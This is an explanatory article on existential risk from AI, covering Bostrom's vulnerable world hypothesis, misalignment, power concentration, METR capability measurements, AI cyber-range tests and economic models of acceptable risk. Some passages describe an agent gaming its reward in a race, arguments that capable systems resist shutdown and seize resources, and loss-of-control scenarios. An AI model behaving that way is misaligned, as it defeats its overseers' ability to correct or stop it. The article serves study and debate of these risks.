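# Existential risk from increasingly powerful AI and the search for a concrete plan to manage it

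## What existential risk from AI is and what a plan for it would contain

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. The worry predates the technology. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. For decades, mostly philosophers and futurists discussed the subject. Since 2023 company heads and governments have discussed it in public, though they differ widely on how large the danger is and what to do about it.

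### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts harms by how many people they affect and how severe they are. A harm is "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. A life sentence is therefore terminal even though the prisoner survives. An existential risk is both global and terminal, unlike a thinning ozone layer, which is global but endurable, or genocide, which is terminal but local. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines existential risk to include both the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential".

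Extinction is therefore only one form of existential catastrophe. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, added two in which people survive: an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation continues "locked into a terrible form". All of these differ from ordinary disasters because they are permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered. The reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, likewise classifies a worldwide but reversible collapse of civilisation as a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

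The definition of existential catastrophe is still imprecise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether the term should apply to an event because of how the future actually turns out or because of what the event did to humanity's prospects at the time. If a war leaves a one in ten chance of rebuilding and the survivors then rebuild, the war was an existential catastrophe only on the second reading. Planners can work without settling this, because on either reading they cannot use the usual way of making technology safe, which is to fix the cause after an accident.

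Permanence also makes the claim hard to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the links an argument for it needs: something hazardous happens through AI, it has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation breaks down, and people then fail to preserve or rebuild enough of it. Evidence for one link does not establish the next. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, that is evidence for the first two links and hardly any for the last. Extinction needs a separate argument, because people are scattered across the planet in very different conditions and some could adapt even to an extreme disaster.

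### Four routes

Misuse means that the AI works as its makers designed it, but a person uses it to cause mass harm. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, listed AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the dangers, according to Bova in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. The AI only has to give rare expertise to someone who would use it for harm, so it needs little independence and doesn't have to outperform people at everything. It is doubtful whether such an attack would be an existential catastrophe, because an engineered pandemic could kill an unprecedented number of people and still leave survivors able to rebuild. Misuse is an existential risk only if attacks are so numerous or severe that they also prevent recovery.

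Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Small cases of misalignment are common. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, describes an agent that developers rewarded for collecting points in a computer race. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never won. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the argument that misalignment could lead to catastrophe to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources. A system that plans well enough would therefore tend to avoid shutdown, whatever its goal.

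An off switch does not obviously solve this. Burden describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a system that acts on numerical values for outcomes. The system resists shutdown if shutdown has a low value, and makes its overseers press the button if the value is high. If the designers tune the values so that the system is indifferent, it takes large risks and forces a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, reaches the bleakest conclusion, that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Much of the older reasoning assumes a machine that consistently maximises some fixed quantity. Humans do not behave that way, as Burden notes, and it is unclear whether very capable AI would.

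Even without misalignment, AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power. A company, a government or a faction within one could use perfectly obedient AI to take power permanently. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and AI that does their jobs would remove that check. The Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction as an example, and Ord's dystopia would fit too. This complicates the search for a plan, because a technique that makes AI reliably obedient would remove the danger from misalignment but leave this one in place or make it worse.

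In gradual disempowerment, people hand decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster or better, institutions come to depend on them, and human influence over events declines. This involves no coup and perhaps no disaster, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could stay alive and even prosper while it happens. They say it would fall short of an existential catastrophe if people kept real decision rights, could replace the systems, and had institutions able to revise the arrangement. Delegation alone doesn't prove that people are being disempowered, since societies delegate all the time. This is hard to plan for because there is no clear moment to sound an alarm.

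Sienicki and Sienicki express a concern common to several of these routes as a gap, G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t), where C<sub>AI</sub>(t) is the relevant capabilities of AI systems at time t and C<sub>control</sub>(t) is the ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Nobody has a scale for either quantity, so the formula is only shorthand. It does make clear that a widening gap need not be dangerous if the safety margin was large to begin with, and that a steady gap may already be too wide.

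### Superintelligence and automated AI research

Nobody has built superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. MIRI gives several reasons to expect that progress would not stall near the human level. Once computers can do a task at all, they have tended to move quickly from below human level to above it. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding processors to a machine is easier than growing a larger brain. The Go example is limited evidence because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. Nobody can run drug trials or diplomacy that way, so work that has to wait on the physical world may speed up much less.

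Good's loop would start in earnest with automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, cites economic models in which such automation compresses many years of progress into months. Laws and treaties usually take years, and engineers might still be testing safeguards designed for one generation of systems when a much stronger one arrived.

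METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found public models with horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever he varied, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the measure on 228 tasks and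 26 AIs and found the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

These are mostly software tasks, and performance on messier work lags. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings from studying Anthropic from the inside: capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of that gain probably comes from AI partially automating AI research.

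In July 2025 the Brookings commentary made the sceptical case that superintelligence was a remote prospect and that there was "still plenty of time" to make it safe, because no evidence showed AI agents close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That reason no longer holds. The commentary also warned that building such systems before solving misalignment would be extremely risky, and this warning now applies to a nearer date than its readers would have expected.

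### A priority without a plan

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement one sentence long. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The sentence contains no measure, date or responsible body, and its drafters did not intend it to. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble more than twice as long gave the purpose as to "open up discussion". Brevity is probably what let so many rivals sign. Pandemics and nuclear accidents, though, have written plans behind them,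 and a roadmap for AI would have to answer the questions that those plans answer:

1. What end state does it aim at?
2. What triggers each step?
3. What do people do when the trigger comes?
4. Who decides?
5. How does anyone check that the others comply?
6. What happens if a step fails?

An office building's fire plan answers these questions on a single sheet. The end state is everyone outside and accounted for. The trigger is the alarm, and the action is to leave by the nearest stairs and gather at a set point. Anyone can decide to evacuate the building by breaking the alarm glass, and a smoke detector can set off the alarm automatically, so nobody has to hold a meeting first. Wardens count heads at the gathering point. If smoke fills one staircase, people use another, and if anyone is missing, the wardens tell the fire brigade who it is and where they were last seen.

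A nuclear plant's emergency plan has to cover emergencies of differing severity and divide responsibility among several authorities. The rules US regulators adopted in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, define four classes of emergency, from an unusual event to a general emergency. Instrument readings chosen in advance determine which class applies. The plant's operator declares the emergency and must alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes. In a general emergency, the operator also recommends evacuation or shelter, but only public officials can order either. The plan also includes backup communication lines, and federal evaluators observe rehearsals.

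Almost all of this is harder to apply to AI. Everyone in a burning building wants the same outcome, whereas some people want a world that never builds superintelligence and others want to build it soon and safely. A smoke detector is also more reliable than any test of AI ability. If a government set a trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, an error of the size that ErnestScribbler describes could set it off at a true horizon of 17 hours or delay it until 92. Checking is harder too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to its internal data but, to keep it from competitors, redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. A public official who had to act on the conclusions could not have examined their basis in the published version. The sixth question is also stricter for AI than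 for a fire, because a fallback only helps if it takes effect while people can still correct or stop the AI systems.

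## How growing technological power raises the risk

Much of the case for worrying about AI rests on an older argument that a civilisation that keeps inventing things may eventually invent something it can't survive. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we haven't drawn one yet because of luck rather than careful policy. If we do draw one, we have no way to un-invent it.

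His main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, Szilard could not have kept this quiet for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. If the government had banned physics, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. No police force could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

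Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present world order, in which states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

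He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. It is still less severe than existential catastrophe because the survivors could rebuild, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk stayed low.

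Bostrom sorts the vulnerabilities by how the devastation comes about:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by using, or risking, enormous destructive force | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
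| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that responsible, well-coordinated people overlook | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

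Different routes to an AI catastrophe fall under different types in the table, so a remedy for one may not help with the others. AI-assisted bioweapons would be Type 1. Bostrom places a race to superintelligence under Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Gradual disempowerment looks like Type 2b, since each firm or ministry gains by delegating a little more to AI. Unnoticed misalignment in a system everyone had agreed to build would be Type 0.

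### Bostrom's remedies and the danger of tyranny

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. He rejects halting all technological development as unrealistic, and by his definition permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones is more practical, though it mostly provides extra time.

Changing people's motives would do little to reduce Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. Devastating civilisation could take one attacker or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers only helps if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of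 a range spanning three powers of ten and 5% of a range spanning six.

That leaves policing and global government. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. To stop all of them, states would have to watch everyone. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each citizen wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious movements, and officers in monitoring stations decide whether to send a drone or the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Surveillance at home does not stop governments from attacking one another, so Types 2a and 2b also require an authority that can compel states.

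Bostrom admits that such a surveillance system would be very useful to a dictator, and he uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for one that a government builds but keeps in reserve. He also concedes that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before anyone used the system, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one begun in panic. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

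The charge of tyranny is stronger when the aim is to reduce existential risk. People could recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it, whereas a permanent world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. A government that built total surveillance to prevent a recoverable disaster might therefore raise the existential risk. Replacing the human officers in Bostrom's monitoring stations with AI would also remove the chance that they refuse an order. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes this point about autocracies in general in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He also fears that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

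### The arithmetic of many actors and many years

Suppose N actors can each cause a catastrophe, and each does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the risk of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p is 0.1%, the yearly risk is about 1% with ten actors, about 10% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand, even though the actors in the larger groups are no more reckless.

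Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which can lead even well-meaning people to cause a disaster. When many people can each take a drastic step, such as publishing a weapon design, each will judge the danger a little differently. With enough people, somebody will underestimate it badly and go ahead.

Amodei gives a reason to expect AI to raise both N and p. Someone able to make and release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose. Exceptions are rare, though one seems to have been Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher thought to be behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. Most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill. If an AI model could guide them through the work step by step, they would join the group of capable actors and be more inclined to violence than the experts already in it. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested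 that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

Amodei thinks the best counter-argument is that such people may not want to use the ability. An engineered disease could infect the attacker, it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and preparing it might take months of patience. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the ability is widespread, but he considers these deterrents flimsy protection over several years and across millions of people.

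The 63% figure assumes independence, which real actors don't have. If a thousand laboratories rely on one safeguard that fails in one year out of a thousand, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 0.1% a year, but a thousand catastrophes would happen together and nobody would be left unharmed to help. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of this kind of correlated failure if essential institutions come to depend on the same AI models. Uncertainty about p also matters. If p is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, its average is still 0.1%, but the yearly risk from a thousand actors is about 43%. Actors also influence one another. One attack inspires imitators, a race encourages everyone to cut corners, and a near miss may frighten actors into taking more care. The formula shows how the number of actors affects the risk, but it can't be used as a forecast.

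Similar arithmetic applies over time. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A constant rate of 0.2% a year gives a risk of 18% over a century and 86% over a thousand years, and eventually makes catastrophe certain. If the rate starts at 0.2% and falls smoothly by half every ten years, the yearly risks add up to 0.2% × 10 / ln 2, or about 2.9%, and the total risk over all time is about 3%. Delaying this decline greatly increases the total risk. If the rate first doubles every ten years for thirty years, peaking at 1.6%, and then begins to halve every ten years, the total is about 35%.

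### When one error is final

Fixing the cause after an accident works because most people survive each error. A safeguard against existential catastrophe has to work the first time, so its designers must rely on theory and on smaller tests that may not resemble real conditions.

Early nuclear tests show that scientists can badly miscalculate the effects of a new technology. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or sea. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the Trinity test of 1945 proved them right. Their report nevertheless called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two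 forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom argues that the mistake could instead have been in the calculation about a runaway reaction.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety for an event that happens at most once. States have gone 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945, but even if the risk had been 2% a year, they would have had about a one in five chance of getting this far. Because the evidence is weak, informed people disagree about the risk. President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between a third and a half, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. The record is even less informative for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, because anyone able to check it would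 find it clean.

### Power, wisdom and slow institutions

Ord describes the present as a time when humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, meaning qualities such as foresight, maturity and the ability to coordinate. He thinks this period began with the Trinity test and can't last long, because people will either get existential risk under control or succumb to it.

Amodei makes much the same point about AI, comparing the present to adolescence. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people appearing in one country in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten mental steps for everyone else's one. He is unsure whether existing social and political systems are mature enough to handle such power. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively, but he also describes a trap in which AI is so valuable that governments find it hard to impose any restraint.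 Amodei runs one of the companies competing for that value, so he sees the pressure up close but also has an interest in his conclusion that stopping is impossible.

It is easier to observe how slowly institutions act than to measure directly whether power is growing faster than wisdom, since neither comes in units. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, but after decades of effort they had agreed to only limited disarmament. Bostrom explains that governments have to be persuaded of the need for an agreement, negotiate its terms and set up the means to carry it out, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. They may also start late, because officials sometimes can't explain a danger in public without teaching people how to cause it. Domestic rules can lag as well. Amodei cites an MIT study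 in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no US federal rule required them to screen their orders.

AI leaves less time to negotiate a treaty than nuclear weapons did. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow roughly a thousandfold during a three-year negotiation.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes a more hopeful view of the historical record. He finds that institutions eventually adapted to writing, printing, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He expects them to adapt to most effects of AI too, but makes an exception for the most extreme risks. He thinks traditional treaties may be too slow because AI models spread cheaply once released.

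How reassuring his list is depends on whose institutions count. It includes the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases that followed 1492, which he describes as a huge demographic shock that states and markets absorbed. Those states and markets were mostly European, and Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind the exchange could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

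### Testing the argument on cyberattacks

Computer hacking is a good test of the claim that AI spreads dangerous ability, because people count the attacks and survive to study them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

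By December the AI Security Institute had a much harder cyber range, Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had gone through a security review and which had no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's two newer models solved it in every completed run, without human help.

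Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The test conditions favored the model. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Other tests confirm the jump, except on the hardest challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares how well GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol attack real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges Irregular rates easy, and from 17% to 39% on those it rates hard. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the ratings are evidently rough.

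AI helps people find and fix software flaws faster than ever, and large technology companies now repair hundreds in a single update. Real-world attacks have grown much less. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that in early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discovery. This is some evidence against the fear that every newly discovered flaw will be used in an attack. But even if attackers exploit only a small, constant share of flaws, doubling the number of flaws doubles the number exploited. Counting exploited flaws also doesn't measure how often attackers use each one or how much damage they do.

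Attackers don't always need new flaws, either. Later that month, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The weaknesses were all familiar, but cheap open models and ready-made hacking tools had let attackers work faster and at lower cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency while leaving their goals largely unchanged.

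So the ability to carry out cyberattacks has become far cheaper within a year, but the harm has not grown as much. It is too early to know whether that gap will last. The November observations predate the institute's December results, and the public versions of these models have safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Victims of hacking can usually restore their systems and learn from the attack, and Amodei considers cyberattacks much less likely than biological attacks to kill people on a large scale.

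### Does technology also make people safer?

Bostrom's urn metaphor leaves out the dangers that inventions remove. Vaccines have saved vast numbers of people, and a civilisation with rockets may be able to deflect an asteroid. Bostrom accepts this, and grants that delay also does harm, since people keep dying of things that better technology could prevent.

Natural causes pose little risk of human extinction, though, so technology can't reduce that risk by much. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and they probably would not have lasted so long if the natural risk of extinction were more than about 0.001% a year. A hazard rate of 0.2% would be 200 times as high. Ord's own estimate of natural existential risk is even lower, about one in 10,000 per century. Technology has clearly helped against smaller natural disasters, such as pandemics and famines, which have killed many millions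 of people.

A stronger objection is that technology can also protect people from other technology. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the politics of AI, argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment in many cases favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Software flaws show how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability x. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it alone found, on average 100 × x × (1 − x). If each side finds 1% of the flaws, the attacker has about one to use. If each finds 50%, the attacker has about 25. If AI then lets both sides find 99%, the attacker is back to about one, and at 99.9% it probably has none.

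Defenders are already searching harder for flaws. The head of the NCSC said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But the calculation depends on defenders repairing every flaw they find before anyone exploits it, and many organisations take weeks to install an update. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). New code also brings new flaws, so both sides may stay near the middle of the range, where the attacker does best.

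The balance also varies between fields, and good defence in one would do little against a catastrophe that came from another. Amodei has some hope that cyber defence can keep pace if people invest in it, but very little for biology. A disease spreads by itself, while the response requires people to quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment on a large scale.

The philosopher David Thorstad instead questions what follows if the risk is high. Ord and many others believe in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad argues that without that fall, reducing the risk today does far less for the long-term future than they think. Let r be the constant risk in each century, and v the value of each century that people survive. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which at 18% a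 century is only about four and a half centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk altogether adds exactly v, the value of one century, because the risk in every later century is still r.

He doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Ord is right that a high rate can't last, but it could end because everyone dies. For an even chance of surviving a million years, humanity would also need an average rate of about 0.00007% a year, nearly 3,000 times lower than 0.2%. Colonies on other planets would protect people against asteroids, but perhaps not against a hostile superintelligence that could follow them there. Economists have modelled whether richer societies would buy enough safety to bring the rate down, and their answers depend heavily on their assumptions.

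There are two good replies to Thorstad's argument. First, it reduces the value of safety only for the distant future, and the eight billion people alive now have reason enough to avoid being killed. Second, some achievements could permanently lower the rate of risk. Reliable defences against engineered disease might do this for one danger, and a superintelligence that people could trust might help with many. But to keep the rate that low for a million years, people would need arrangements that almost nobody could overturn, which is uncomfortably close to the permanent regime that critics of Bostrom's remedies fear.

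## How much risk would be acceptable

Any plan short of a permanent ban on powerful AI leaves some chance of catastrophe, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Economists weigh the risk against what people would gain by accepting it. Safety engineers set a limit in advance and require designers to show that their designs stay below it. For AI, the two methods give answers that differ by many orders of magnitude, and both require an estimate of how dangerous AI is, which nobody can measure.

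### Growth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, treats advanced AI as a gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, each year of using it makes everyone about 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to find out what determines how much risk is acceptable.

He first converts the risk of death into lost consumption. A standard US estimate values the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. AI offers a gain of 10%, so the first year is worth the risk. In general, society should keep using the AI until v = g/δ, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, g is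 the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. In this example, v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop when v reaches 10, the value of g/δ.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Then v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so nobody should start at all.

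The answer changes so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ = 2. By Jones's numbers, a year of life is worth 6 units today, 6.5 with twice the consumption, and 7 with infinite wealth. A planner who could swap today's living standards for infinite wealth would accept at most a one in seven chance of killing everyone. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

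That figure comes from Jones's richer model, in which society takes the whole risk once, at the moment it adopts the AI. The model also allows for AI that halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
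| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives account for most of the acceptable risk in the lower two rows. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5% and makes the future worth a third more. A planner would accept a 25% chance of extinction for that alone. But in the model, people can get longer lives only by taking that risk. If doctors could achieve some of the same improvement with less dangerous AI, the acceptable risk would be lower.

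Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and gives later years less weight. At γ = 2, if AI brings infinite wealth and nothing else, discounting later years less lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also lengthens lives, discounting less raises it from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and concedes that many people would disagree.

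Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the simple model to allow for growth without AI, which makes a high risk harder to justify because people who forgo AI still get richer. A correction posted in August 2025 explained that a coding error had hidden cases in which a pause was best, which shows that small mistakes in such sensitive models can reverse their recommendations.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build the AI regardless and asks what safety would then be worth to Americans who care only about their own lives. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than the country's yearly output per person. In his main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output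 would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of output in limiting the spread of Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

Jones then varied his assumptions at random in 10 million simulations. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Zero is best if, for example, the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if money is a fifth as effective as in the main case. Nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk, so the 15.8% isn't precise enough to use as a budget. It does show that spending a lot can be sensible without any concern for distant generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

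Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to reduce catastrophic risk. They add that arguments based on the distant future go too far for a democracy, because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### If waiting is dangerous too

In Jones's model, the planner can avoid the risk of extinction by declining the gamble. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead starts from a world that already has dangerous technology. If that world stops developing technology, its annual risk of catastrophe stays the same, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If later technology would be safer, faster development shortens the dangerous stage. At a risk of 0.5% a year, for example, the total risk is 18% if the stage lasts 40 years and 9.5% if it lasts 20.

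Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why later stages might be safer. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. The hazard rate could therefore rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in growing economies. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

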